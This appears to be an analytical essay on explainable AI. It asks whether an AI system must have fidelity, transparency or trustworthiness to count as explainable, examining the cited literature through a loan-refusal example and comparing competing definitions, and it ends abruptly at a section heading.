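# Whether an AI system that lacks fidelity, transparency or trustworthiness can be called explainable

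## What it means to explain an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so there are no written rules to look up, and a neural network may perform millions of multiplications to produce a single answer. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) traces interest in the problem to the expert systems of the 1970s, though research accelerated only in the 2010s.

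These researchers want AI systems to be explainable, which roughly means that someone can come to understand some aspect of a system through explanations. There is little agreement beyond that about whether the explanations have to be accurate, or whether anyone has to be able to see how the system works inside or to trust it. *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (Emamirad, Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues, 2023) passed on a demanding answer from earlier literature. Stating it exactly requires defining some terms first.

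### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model, a mathematical function trained on past cases, to decide on personal loans. The model's inputs, called features, are the applicant's income, the amount requested, time in the current job, length of credit history, and whether the applicant rents. It returns a prediction, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of default. The bank refuses anyone whose prediction is above 0.30. Ruth earns 30,000 a year, has held her job for eight months and asks to borrow 12,000. The model returns 0.41, so the bank turns her down.

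Three people now want an explanation. Ruth wants to know why the model made its decision and what she could do about it. An engineer at the bank wants to know whether the model has picked up a fault in the data. An auditor wants to know whether the model treats applicants in general as the law and the bank's policy require.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) cites two American laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, that require lenders to give reasons for certain credit decisions. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, describes what different people want explained. A refused applicant wants the main reasons and a way to reverse the decision, a developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident, and a regulator wants to understand the system as a whole.

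In the philosophy of science, the thing to be explained is called the explanandum. Ruth's explanandum is one refusal, and the auditor's is the model's general behaviour. It helps to state the explanandum exactly, because "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "which facts pushed my score up?" or "why is the limit 0.30?" Studying the model can't answer the second question, because the bank's managers chose the limit.

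An explanation's target group is the people it is meant for. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, judge an explanation by a representative member of that group, someone with its typical knowledge and abilities. A bar chart that works for applicants generally therefore still counts as an explanation even if one applicant cannot read it. A page of raw model parameters may explain something to an engineer but nothing to a typical applicant.

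### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single prediction. "Your score was high mainly because the loan equals 40 per cent of your income" is a local explanation of Ruth's refusal. A global explanation covers the whole model's behaviour. An example is "Across last year's applications, the ratio of loan to income affected scores more than any other feature, and scores rose steeply once the ratio passed 30 per cent."

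Even many local explanations may not add up to a global one, and a global one may not explain an individual case. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and examined what drove its predictions. Income pushed the estimated risk in the same direction for only 53 per cent of the applicants they examined. An auditor who learned from Ruth's case that income lowers risk, and assumed the same of every applicant, would be wrong nearly half the time.

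### Simple models and explanations after the fact

The bank could avoid much of the difficulty by using a simpler model, such as a short decision tree. The tree might first check whether the loan is more than 30 per cent of the applicant's income. If it isn't, the bank lends. If it is, the bank lends only if the applicant has held the same job for two years. Ruth can trace her own path through the tree, and the auditor can read all of it. Such a model is intrinsically interpretable, meaning it is simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

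Sokol and Flach point out that a decision tree loses its explanatory power as it grows, because people can no longer take in its structure, even though every branch remains visible. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reserves the label "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees. A regression with hundreds of features does not qualify, although a reader can still interpret each coefficient individually.

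Banks also have a reason to prefer complicated models. Pratama and Tseng observe that tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, beat simpler scoring models by a margin lenders are unwilling to give up. So lenders usually keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, made after the model is built and without changing it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) distinguish interpretability, a passive characteristic of a model, from explainability, an active one that involves some procedure to clarify what the model does.

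One such procedure is to build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. The engineer collects 10,000 old applications, records what the bank's model decides on each, and trains a short decision tree to predict those decisions. Whether the applicants repaid is irrelevant, since the tree is meant only to copy the model. If the tree agrees with the model on 9,200 applications, the auditor has a readable account of the model that is wrong for the other 800. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the model. A widely used method called LIME builds a surrogate for a single applicant. It fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of that applicant's data, which gives a local explanation.

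Feature attribution divides a prediction among the features. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. It averages how far the prediction moves when a feature's actual value comes in, over the different orders in which the features could come in. If the model's average prediction is 0.22, Ruth's 0.41 might break down like this:

0.22 (average) + 0.14 (loan relative to income) + 0.08 (short time in job) + 0.02 (renting) − 0.05 (long credit history) = 0.41

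The engineer will find this useful, but Ruth may misread it, because the 0.14 does not mean that a smaller loan would lower her score by that amount. To learn that, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "had you asked for 8,000, your score would have been 0.27 and we would have lent." The bank still has to choose a counterfactual that the applicant can act on. Sokol and Flach give the example of an applicant who learns that being ten years younger would have secured the loan.

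Finally, an explanation can be a reason stated in ordinary language, such as "we declined your application because the loan is large for your income." Arya and colleagues describe a method that trains a model on past decisions and the explanations loan officers wrote for them, so that it produces a decision and a reason together. They call such a model self-explaining and note that its inner workings need not be interpretable. A bank can also ask a general-purpose language model for the reason.

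The fluency of an explanation therefore does not show that it is accurate. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four language models predict loan repayment. They asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the answers with SHAP values for that model's predictions. The models' answers matched the SHAP values for between three and eight of twelve features, compared with four expected from guessing. All four were open models of at most nine billion parameters, far weaker than those now in use, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that a model's stated reasons can differ from the measured influence of its features, so someone has to compare the two.

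A local explanation covers one case, and a global explanation covers all of them. A model-specific method works only on one type of model, while a model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. Emamirad and colleagues treat "local" as another name for "model-specific" and "global" as another name for "model-agnostic", but LIME is a counterexample because it is both local and model-agnostic.

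### Functional and non-functional

Software engineers use another pair of terms for the requirements they write when planning a system. Functional requirements specify what the system must do, such as accept an application and return a decision. Non-functional requirements specify how well it must do this, or what qualities and limits it must meet, such as answering within two seconds and keeping applicants' data secure.

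The distinction between functional and non-functional requirements is not clear-cut. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Glinz compared thirteen sources, two of which never defined "non-functional", and found no consensus on what the term meant. Glinz thought it too coarse to separate what a system does from how it does it, and defined a non-functional requirement as an attribute of a system or a constraint on it. The classification also depends partly on wording. A requirement that the system prevent unauthorised access to customer data is non-functional by every definition Glinz collected, but the same need becomes a functional requirement when it is written as a demand that the database admit only users with an approved name and password.

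The loan system's requirements have the same problem. "Refused applicants shall be able to understand why" sounds like a quality requirement, and "every refusal letter shall list the three largest attributions" sounds like a functional requirement. Glinz's solution was to classify requirements by the concern behind them rather than by their wording.

Requirements engineers usually call explainability as a whole a non-functional requirement. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021), a review of 229 papers, classifies it this way. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classification is still common and that explainability requirements are hard to write because they must specify who needs an explanation, in what context and form, in how much detail, and how anyone will check the result.

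Emamirad and colleagues instead apply the words "functional" and "non-functional" to the properties that make up explainability. Fidelity is their example of a functional property. Their non-functional properties include transparency (how far people can see and follow a model's inner workings), understanding, reasoning and trustworthiness (whether people should rely on a system for a given task).

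A requirements engineer would find this odd, because fidelity is how well an explanation reproduces the model, which on Glinz's definition looks like an attribute and therefore non-functional. More importantly, the survey requires a system to have transparency, understandability and trustworthiness to count as explainable, whereas Chazette and colleagues list them among 57 qualities that explainability can affect, and so treat them as possible benefits of it.

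### Explainable systems and good explanations

Whether a system is explainable depends on whether anyone or anything can produce explanations of it that work for the target group. This is separate from whether a particular explanation, such as a letter, chart or tree, is good. Bohlender and Köhl keep the two apart by first defining an explanation, then calling a system explainable if there is some means of producing one for a given explanandum and target group. The means can be another program or a human expert.

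A system that someone could explain well can still produce a bad explanation. Pratama and Tseng gave the four strongest factors in a credit decision to a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and had it write the rationale. In one case they audited, the rationale described three of the four factors as raising the risk, although the attributions had scored them as lowering it. Ruth would have received a false letter, but the engineer could still have read the correct signs from the attributions.

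An explanation can also be true and still fail its recipient. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family applying for public housing in the United States whose assets exceeded the limit and who also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone barred them. A language model correctly cited the assets to explain the refusal, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals of this kind, where several rules might apply at once. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 per cent cited nothing whose change would have reversed the decision. Frontier models did far better, identifying such a change in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. An auditor who only wants to confirm that the refusal had a legal basis might be content with the assets alone, so the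 quality of an explanation can depend on its target group.

The question of whether something is an explanation is easily merged with the question of whether it is a good one, sometimes deliberately. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) first defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding, and states that an explanation need not be correct or good. It then proposes a revised definition that requires the information to be provably correct and to measurably help. Because the paper defines an explainable system as one able to produce explanations, the revision also makes it harder for a system to count as explainable. If a bank's letters help applicants understand its decisions but nobody can prove the letters correct, the bank has an explainable system under the original definition but not under the revised one.

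Emamirad and colleagues report a claim from earlier literature that an AI agent is not explainable unless it supports both functional properties, such as fidelity, and non-functional ones, such as transparency, understanding, reasoning and trustworthiness.

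## Where the claim comes from and what its sources say

The claim is a single sentence in a survey that Emamirad and colleagues, four researchers at the Australian National University, posted in March 2023. They wanted to judge explanation methods by how well these serve different users, both novices and experts. Their framework comes from general systems theory, which studies a thing as a set of interacting parts. One part of explainable AI in their framework is "properties of explainability", which they cover in three sentences.

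In their survey, Emamirad and colleagues place explainability at the intersection of several properties, which often depend on both the model and its user. They divide these properties into functional and non-functional ones. They then report an argument that "an AI agent is not explainable if it does not support both properties", citing works by Lipton, Hoffman and colleagues, Hagras, and Doran and colleagues. They add no argument of their own, so the claim depends on what those four works contain.

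The survey's formal definition of explainable AI does not mention fidelity or transparency. It describes a system of elements, methods and behaviours which ensures that AI agents and their outputs are "understood and trusted by relevant users". Fidelity may be implied, since users who believe a false account of a model have arguably not understood the model, but the survey does not say so. The definition also requires users' trust, which is an attitude, whereas the list of properties includes trustworthiness, which a system can have or lack whether or not its users trust it.

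The claim is also in some tension with the survey's opening pages, where Emamirad and colleagues complain that researchers use "explainability", "transparency" and "interpretability" interchangeably although the meanings differ. They say that transparency concerns the computation inside the system, while explainability concerns a rationale that end users can follow. They can still make transparency a condition of explainability without contradicting themselves, but because the two are distinct, that condition needs an argument.

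### From reasons for wanting explanations to conditions on them

The survey's wording is closest to a passage in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, a short position paper by Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017). They discuss the "external traits" that people want from explainable systems: confidence, trust, safety, ethicality and fairness. Citing Lipton, they report that "some authors" deny that a system without these traits is explainable, but they do not say that they agree. Fidelity is not among the traits, so the passage does not support the functional half of the claim.

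Doran and colleagues also point out that such traits depend partly on the user. A person's trust in a system varies with past experience and with a general bias for or against AI. If explainability required trust, the bank's loan model could be explainable to an applicant who likes computers but not to one who doesn't, even if both understood the same explanation equally well.

They do require a "truly explainable" system to produce the line of reasoning itself, because users who have to work one out from rules or highlighted pictures may arrive at different explanations, depending on their background knowledge. This condition is relevant to "reasoning", one of the survey's four non-functional properties, but helps little with the other three. They sketch a design that attaches a reasoning engine to a model whose inner workings may stay hidden. They also doubt that an explanation has to be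 complete. A doctor, for example, may simplify a diagnosis and even build on a patient's partly inaccurate ideas about the illness, which is hard to reconcile with a strict demand for fidelity.

For the view of "some authors", the survey cites Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which reports a different view. The 2016 version notes that some papers treat interpretability as a prerequisite for trust, such as a 2015 doctoral thesis by Been Kim and the 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that introduced LIME. The later magazine version, which the survey cites, has the same remark.

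Kim and Ribeiro's group, as Lipton reports them, hold that people will not trust a model unless it is interpretable. Applied to trust, the necessity claim is the reverse, that a model is not explainable unless people trust it. Suppose the bank replaced its model with a two-line decision tree that refused everyone who rents. Ruth and the auditor could read the tree in seconds, and they would then have good reason to distrust it. This is a counterexample to the view that Doran and colleagues attribute to "some authors", but it does not contradict Kim or Ribeiro, who never said that every interpretable model earns trust.

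The belief that trust needs interpretability was common. *Trust in AI* (2022) rejects this belief, but collects statements of it from an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Google's guidance on good practice and several researchers. It also cites Lipton to show how widespread the belief is, though Lipton reported the belief in order to question it.

Lipton complains that nobody defines trust. If it means confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. It might instead mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding is of no use. Or it might mean confidence that the model will serve its real purpose as well as the objective it was trained on. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. The force may trust the forecasts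 to be accurate but not trust the model to account for racial bias in its training data. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Nothing is lost by relying on a model that errs only where people also err, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need a supervisor.

In Lipton's paper, trust is one of several motives for wanting interpretability. The others are finding causes, coping with new conditions, giving useful information to a human decision-maker, and checking that decisions are fair and ethical. Lipton thinks that, whatever the motive, people ask for an interpretation when accuracy on test cases fails to capture what they care about. Trust and fairness also appear among the external traits in Doran and colleagues' paper. Their summary seems to have turned reasons for wanting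 interpretable systems into requirements for an explainable system, which the survey then apparently repeated with fidelity added.

The rest of Lipton's paper makes it an awkward source for any single condition. Lipton denies that interpretability is one concept and separates transparency from post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without showing how a model works. Anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should therefore define the term first, and anyone who offers post-hoc explanations should also state their purpose and show evidence that they achieve it. The necessity claim meets none of these requirements, because it does not define "explainable".

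Lipton gives no firmer support for requiring fidelity. He describes a system in which one model played a game and a second learned to explain its moves by imitating what human players had said about theirs. The explanations might sound plausible but misdescribe how the first model chose its moves. Lipton warns that such explanations can mislead, but still classifies them as post-hoc interpretability.

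Lipton writes about interpretability, a word the survey reserves for formal information about a model that helps only experts. In the survey's terms, Lipton's paper is therefore about something other than explainability. In the magazine version, Lipton also remarks that the predictive models of the day could not reason. If "reasoning" in the survey meant an ability of the model, none of those models would be explainable. Emamirad and colleagues more likely meant that an explanation should set out a line of reasoning.

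### Explanations that work for somebody

The two remaining citations deal more with the person who receives the explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, ask how to tell whether an explanation has worked and propose ways to measure it. They treat explaining as an interaction with a user, so the same words may be an explanation for one person and not for another, depending on what each needs, already knows and wants to do. For example, a page of raw parameters could explain the loan model to an engineer but not to Ruth, and nobody could tell this from the page alone.

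This gives some support to one item on the survey's list, understanding, since an interaction that doesn't improve the user's understanding has hardly explained anything. It gives less support to the others. Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, and the user's goal is a feeling of trust in only one of them, "What will it do next?" In their model, good explanations improve the user's understanding of the system, which then leads to appropriate trust. Their questionnaire includes an item on whether an explanation lets the user judge when not to trust the system. An explanation that made the auditor rightly suspicious of the loan model would score well on that item.

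Of the four cited works, *Toward Human-Understandable, Explainable AI* (Hagras, 2018) gives the claim the most support. Hagras defines explainable AI as AI whose actions humans can easily understand and analyse, and treats "transparent AI" and "interpretable AI" as other names for it. Hagras considers formats that only AI specialists can read insufficient, because lay users and experts in other fields must be able to test a system against their own experience. The definition therefore includes understanding and, at least in name, transparency.

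Hagras also discusses fidelity, drawing on Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME. An explanation can rarely match a model completely unless it fully describes the model. To be meaningful, though, it must at least be locally faithful, which means it matches the model's behaviour for cases close to the one it explains. If, according to a LIME explanation, a smaller loan would lower Ruth's score, this should hold for applications much like hers, though it may fail for a rich applicant with a long credit history. Local faithfulness is a necessary condition of the functional kind, but Ribeiro and colleagues impose it on explanations, and Hagras does not turn it into a rule about which AI systems are explainable.

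Hagras also writes that explainability "sits at the intersection" of several areas of research, including transparency, causality, bias, fairness and safety. The list comes from an article by Wierzynski on Intel's website, and most of its entries are questions for researchers. The safety question is whether people can gain confidence in a system's reliability *without* an explanation of how it reaches its conclusions. The survey opens its passage on properties with almost the same words, but it calls the research areas properties and credits Doran and colleagues.

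Hagras's paper mainly recommends fuzzy logic. A lending rule such as "if income is high and the applicant owns a home, then good customer" is easy to read, but ordinary logic needs an exact point at which income becomes high. If that point is $100,000, people earning $99,999 and $100,001 fall on opposite sides of it. Fuzzy logic allows degrees, so an income of $150,000 might count as high to degree 0.7 and low to degree 0.3, roughly as if seven people in ten would call it high. Type-2 fuzzy logic, which Hagras favours, lets the degree itself range, say from 0.3 to 0.5, because experts at different banks define high income differently. Hagras argues that such rules let people read a model, add their own knowledge to it and come to trust it fully, so trust is again a result of readability. Elsewhere, Hagras says that explanations should help people decide when to trust an AI and when to distrust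 it.

Hagras quotes a committee of the British House of Lords that treats transparency and explainability as alternatives. The committee wrote that AI systems should be intelligible, and that this might take the form of "technical transparency, explainability, or indeed both", depending on the context and the stakes. It expected explainability to be more useful than technical transparency to citizens and consumers. If a system can have either one without the other, transparency is not a condition of being explainable.

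### Whether the qualities are "non-functional"

The survey cites a fifth work, a 2017 journal article, for the label "non-functional". Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies of systems that give advice, from medical expert systems to film recommenders. They do not call the qualities non-functional. Their scheme has three levels: what the system's owner wants, such as returning customers; the qualities users perceive in the system; and the purposes of the explanations themselves. Trust is one of the perceived qualities, and transparency is one of the purposes. Software engineers often call qualities of a system non-functional, so the survey's label is a fair description of trust, but it fits transparency less well.

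Nunes and Jannach merged "transparency" and "understanding" under "transparency" because earlier authors had used the two terms for much the same purpose. The survey lists them as two properties and cites their review for both. Nunes and Jannach also distinguish transparency from perceived transparency, because users may believe that an explanation shows how a system works when it does not. This is again the problem of fidelity, and here it arises within transparency, which the survey classes as non-functional.

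Their counts suggest that designers rarely aimed for everything on the survey's list. Of the studies that proposed a technique or described a tool, 124 (65 per cent) had a single stated purpose for their explanations, and only one had as many as five. Transparency was the most common purpose, and some researchers expected it to lead to trust. The counts do not refute the claim, because a system can have qualities its designers never mentioned.

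### Applying the claim to the survey's own methods

Emamirad and colleagues marked eleven methods for the properties they discuss, which makes it possible to see what the claim would rule out.

| Method | Kind of method | Functional property | Transparency | Understanding | Reasoning | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Tensor | Knowledge-based | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| LIME | Surrogate model | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
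| LORE | Surrogate model | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| XExplore | Surrogate model | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| A recommender with no name | Knowledge-based | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| CI&CU | Multiple decision criteria | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| ARM | Trained on explanations | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| xDNN | Typical examples | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| SFIMP | Feature importance | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| DeepLIFT | Feature importance | | | ✓ | | |
| GA2M | Additive model | | | ✓ | | |

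If an explainable system needs every property in the table, none of the eleven methods produces one. Five are marked in the functional column and three for transparency, but none for both. Deep Tensor comes closest, with every property except transparency. If one functional and one non-functional property are enough, the five methods with the functional mark pass. The non-functional requirement excludes no method, because all eleven are marked for understanding.

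Six of the eleven methods fail on either reading, including xDNN, whose name stands for "explainable deep neural networks". The survey does not draw that conclusion. It presents all eleven as approaches to explainable AI and criticises them mainly for neglecting novices, so it evidently does not use the claim as a test.

The marks are doubtful evidence in any case, as GA2M shows. GA2M is an intrinsically interpretable model that adds up separate terms, each of which depends on one feature or a pair of features. A bank could plot one curve for income, another for time in the job, and so on, and the graphs together would be the model. Such a model has perfect fidelity because it matches itself exactly, yet the survey leaves both the functional and transparency columns blank. The marks probably record the topics of the papers that introduced the methods, since the survey comments that only a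 few methods "discuss" fidelity. GA2M's inventors had little reason to discuss it because they had no second model to compare with the first.

### What the claim could mean

The phrase "both properties" is part of the problem, because the survey has just named five properties and added "among others". "Both" most naturally refers to the two kinds of property, which favours the looser reading, that a system needs at least one of each kind. The stricter reading requires every property, and nobody could confirm that a system met that requirement because "among others" leaves the list open.

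It is also unclear what the properties are supposed to belong to. The claim is about an "AI agent", but the table is about methods of explanation such as LIME, which is not an AI agent. Fidelity is a relation between a model and an explanation of it, so a loan model doesn't have fidelity on its own, and the same model may have one faithful explanation and one unfaithful one. Understanding is a property of people, while trustworthiness can belong to the system, if people should rely on its loan decisions, or to the explanation, if people should believe its account of those decisions.

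Whether the bank's system counts as explainable depends on the reading. Suppose its surrogate tree agrees with the complicated model often enough to count as faithful. On the looser reading, the system is explainable, because it has a faithful explanation that the auditor understands. On the stricter reading, applied to the system, it is not explainable, because the complicated model is still not transparent. If the stricter reading is applied to the explanation instead, that objection no longer applies, because the tree is transparent.

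The claim could be true even though its sourcing is weak. Parts of it could be defended without the four citations, for instance by arguing that an auditor who studies a surrogate tree that often disagrees with the model learns about the tree and not the model. The stricter reading is harder to defend than the looser one, because a single explainable system that lacks one listed property refutes it. The two-line tree that refuses all renters is such a system. It is faithful to itself, open to inspection and easy to understand, but nobody should rely on it to decide who gets a loan. The tree does not refute the looser reading, which would take an explainable system with no functional properties or no non-functional ones.

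## Competing definitions of an explainable system

Whether any system refutes the looser reading depends on what "explainable" means, and researchers disagree about that. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for interpreting models that analyse brain scans, reports that AI research still has no formal definition of the word. The proposed definitions lead to different conclusions about the same loan system.

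Suppose the bank could hand out any of four documents about its model:

- a letter in which a small language model correctly tells Ruth that the size of her loan and her short time in the job counted against her, but wrongly adds that her long credit history did too
- the breakdown of her score into contributions from each feature
- the surrogate tree, which agrees with the model on 9,200 of 10,000 old applications
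- a printout of every parameter in the model and every calculation that led from Ruth's application to 0.41

### Explainable to whom, and by what means

Bohlender and Köhl define explainability in terms of explanation. A representation of some information explains X to a target group G if and only if any representative member of G who processes the representation comes to understand X. A system is explainable by a means M, for X and G, if and only if M can produce such a representation.

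On this definition, a system is explainable only to a particular audience and with regard to a particular aspect of the system. The bank's system might be explainable to the engineer but not to Ruth, or explainable as regards one refusal but not the model's overall behaviour. Explainability also depends on who or what can give the explanation. The model returns only a number, so it is not what Bohlender and Köhl call self-explainable, but it may still be explainable if an engineer can compute the breakdown and put it into words. The system would not be explainable if a good explanation existed in theory but nobody and nothing could produce it.

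The definition includes fidelity only implicitly, through the word "information", which Bohlender and Köhl use in a technical sense. A road map carries information about the roads because it would have been different if the roads had been different. Information in this sense cannot be false, though a representation can still misrepresent its subject. A faithful explanation carries the information someone needs to understand X, and its apparent meaning matches that information. Bohlender and Köhl contrast this with "made up stories". The letter about Ruth's credit history is partly such a story, because the language model would have written the same sentence whether her credit history had raised or lowered the score.

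The word "understand" also makes fidelity relevant, because Bohlender and Köhl do not count merely feeling that one has understood. For example, Ruth might finish the letter satisfied and then close her oldest account, which would probably worsen her next score.

Accurate information is not enough either. Bohlender and Köhl describe a navigation system that takes a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction. The system's message log records the accident that caused the detour, but an average driver could not make sense of the log. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would explain the detour. The printout of the loan model has the same problem as the log, because it contains everything relevant to the decision to refuse Ruth but in a form she cannot use.

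It is less clear how much fidelity the definition requires. Bohlender and Köhl describe accuracy as a quality in which explanations may differ, and leave it for future work. The surrogate tree could plausibly help the auditor understand how the model treats applicants in general, although the tree is wrong about 8 per cent of them. But it would not help the auditor understand any of the 800 decisions it gets wrong.

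Trust appears in their paper only as a reason for wanting to understand a system. If the auditor understood the loan model and concluded that the bank should scrap it, the model would still be explainable to the auditor.

Chazette and colleagues give a similar definition, based on a literature review and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. A system is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer can enable A to understand X in C by giving A a body of information. Their main addition is the context, which covers the person, the system, the task and the surroundings, including the time available and the stakes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) also relate explanations to the time available in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, whereas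 people deciding on a loan may have time for a long one. The breakdown of Ruth's score might therefore explain to Ruth why she was refused if an adviser goes through it with her for half an hour, but not if she sees it for a minute at the counter.

Chazette and colleagues do not say that the information has to be true. Their definition requires fidelity only if nobody can understand a refusal from a false account of it, and whether anyone can depends on one's theory of understanding. They clearly do not make trust a condition, since their catalogue of the effects of explainability records that it can reduce people's trust as well as increase it.

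### An accurate proxy that people can follow

Other definitions explicitly include fidelity. Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. They measure fidelity by comparing the proxy's answers with the model's, so the surrogate tree scores 92 per cent. A perfect proxy for a model that is biased against renters will also be biased against them.

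Barredo Arrieta and colleagues repeat the "accurate proxy" wording in their list of terms and credit it to Guidotti and colleagues, but their own definition leaves accuracy out. They call an AI explainable to a given audience if it offers details or reasons that make its functioning "clear or easy to understand". The partly false letter is easy to understand, but it may not make the model's functioning clear. Someone could argue from the word "functioning" that the definition requires fidelity, though Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not.

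Their wording is also stricter than Bohlender and Köhl's in that the AI itself has to produce the details or reasons. A loan model that returns only a number would not meet their definition, however well the bank's engineer could explain it, unless "AI" is taken to include the software that computes the breakdown.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also quote a description of explainable AI from DARPA, an American military research agency, which mentions users' understanding and appropriate trust. They call this description incomplete because people want explanations for other purposes, such as checking fairness or finding causes. Like Lipton, they treat trust as one purpose among several.

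The most detailed two-part definition comes from medicine. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, count an AI system as explainable in either of two cases. The model that makes the predictions may be intrinsically interpretable, or it may come with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. They then break down both properties:

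- An explanation is interpretable if it is clear, meaning that it gives a single rationale which is similar for similar cases, and parsimonious, meaning that it is compact.
- An explanation is faithful if it is complete, meaning that it gives enough information to compute the model's output for a given input, and sound, meaning that it is true to the model.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) argued in *Explaining Explanations* that interpretability alone is insufficient. They mention trust only as one of three alternatives, saying that explainable models can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust, *or* give insight into the causes of decisions.

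If all four of Markus and colleagues' conditions must be fully met, none of the bank's documents passes. The letter is unsound. The breakdown may be sound, but nobody could use it to compute another applicant's score, so it does not describe the whole model. The tree gives an answer for every application, but the answer is sometimes wrong. The printout is complete and sound but far from compact. The bank's system would therefore not be explainable, and neither would most systems that rely on post-hoc explanations.

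Markus and colleagues cannot have meant this, because they present feature attributions and explanations of single predictions as ways to make a system explainable. They also say that the relative importance of interpretability and fidelity depends on why someone wants the explanation. Gilpin and colleagues propose judging a method across the range of its explanations, from the simplest to the most complete. Both groups treat fidelity as a matter of degree, so a definition that divides systems into explainable and unexplainable needs a threshold, which Markus and colleagues do not set.

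Researchers also disagree about the completeness condition. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found that some treat completeness as part of fidelity, while others list it separately. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) takes the second view, on which an explanation that omits secondary factors is incomplete but still faithful, as long as what remains is true of the model. A letter that gave Ruth only the two largest factors, with the correct signs, would be faithful on this view but not on Markus and colleagues' definition.

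Markus and colleagues treat understanding differently from Bohlender and Köhl. They describe interpretability as how well a human can understand an explanation, and accept that this varies with the user, but their conditions for it are features of the explanation itself. A one-line rule such as "refuse if x7 > 0.3" is compact and gives similar rationales for similar cases, but Ruth would not understand it unless someone told her that x7 was the ratio of her loan to her income.

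In their scheme, a model is explainable if it is transparent, meaning interpretable by itself, but an opaque model can also qualify through a post-hoc explanation. They treat trustworthiness as a separate goal and adopt a European expert group's view that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Explanations may help people check for these qualities but cannot guarantee them. They also think a model can have qualities such as fairness and robustness without being explainable.

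### Proof as part of the definition

Leue and colleagues' first definition is more lenient than any of these, since it only requires an explanation to *contribute* to a representative person's understanding of X, in a context and with some goal. The letter would probably count, despite its mistake, because Ruth learns from it that she asked for too much. The goal may be users' trust, but the definition does not require that trust.

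Their revised definition requires an explanation to be "provably correct", meaning that it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context. The bank could meet this standard for some statements. It can run the loan model again with a request for 8,000, obtain 0.27, and so prove that Ruth would have got the smaller loan. It would struggle to prove "we refused you *because* the loan was large", since attribution methods can disagree about what mattered most. Any statement about Ruth's actual finances also depends on whether the bank's records are right. Leue and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difficulty, since a model of the context always idealises it. The revised definition also requires a measurable contribution to understanding, so the bank would have to test its letters on people, for instance by asking applicants afterwards what would have changed the decision.

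The argument for the revision rests partly on two imagined scenes at a city junction. In one, an ambulance driver who cannot see the traffic ahead asks a traffic-management system for a fast and safe way through. The driver needs a correct answer, and has more reason to trust the system if it can prove its answers. This is a good reason to require correct explanations from such a system, but it does not show that an incorrect explanation is not an explanation.

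Leue and colleagues concede in their conclusion that correctness and measurable benefit "are not necessary for explanations". They still propose adding both to the definition, because they consider explanations based on false information undesirable. Under the revised definition, however, anything based on false information would not count as an explanation.

The two positions are compatible if the revision is a proposal about how engineers should use the word from now on. Leue and colleagues want a basis for standards and certification, and standards often narrow the meaning of ordinary words. A trade body might reserve the word "chocolate" for products with a certain share of cocoa, but this would not show that bars with less cocoa were never chocolate. On this interpretation, their definition is not evidence for the necessity claim, because it would make fidelity necessary only by agreement,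 and someone who rejected the agreement would not be mistaken.

The narrower usage also has a practical drawback. A bank that sends applicants helpful but unproven letters would get the same label as a bank that tells them nothing, and the auditor would want to distinguish the two. Leue and colleagues already list correctness and understandability as separate requirements, so a standard could demand both without changing what "explanation" means.

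### Complexity as no obstacle

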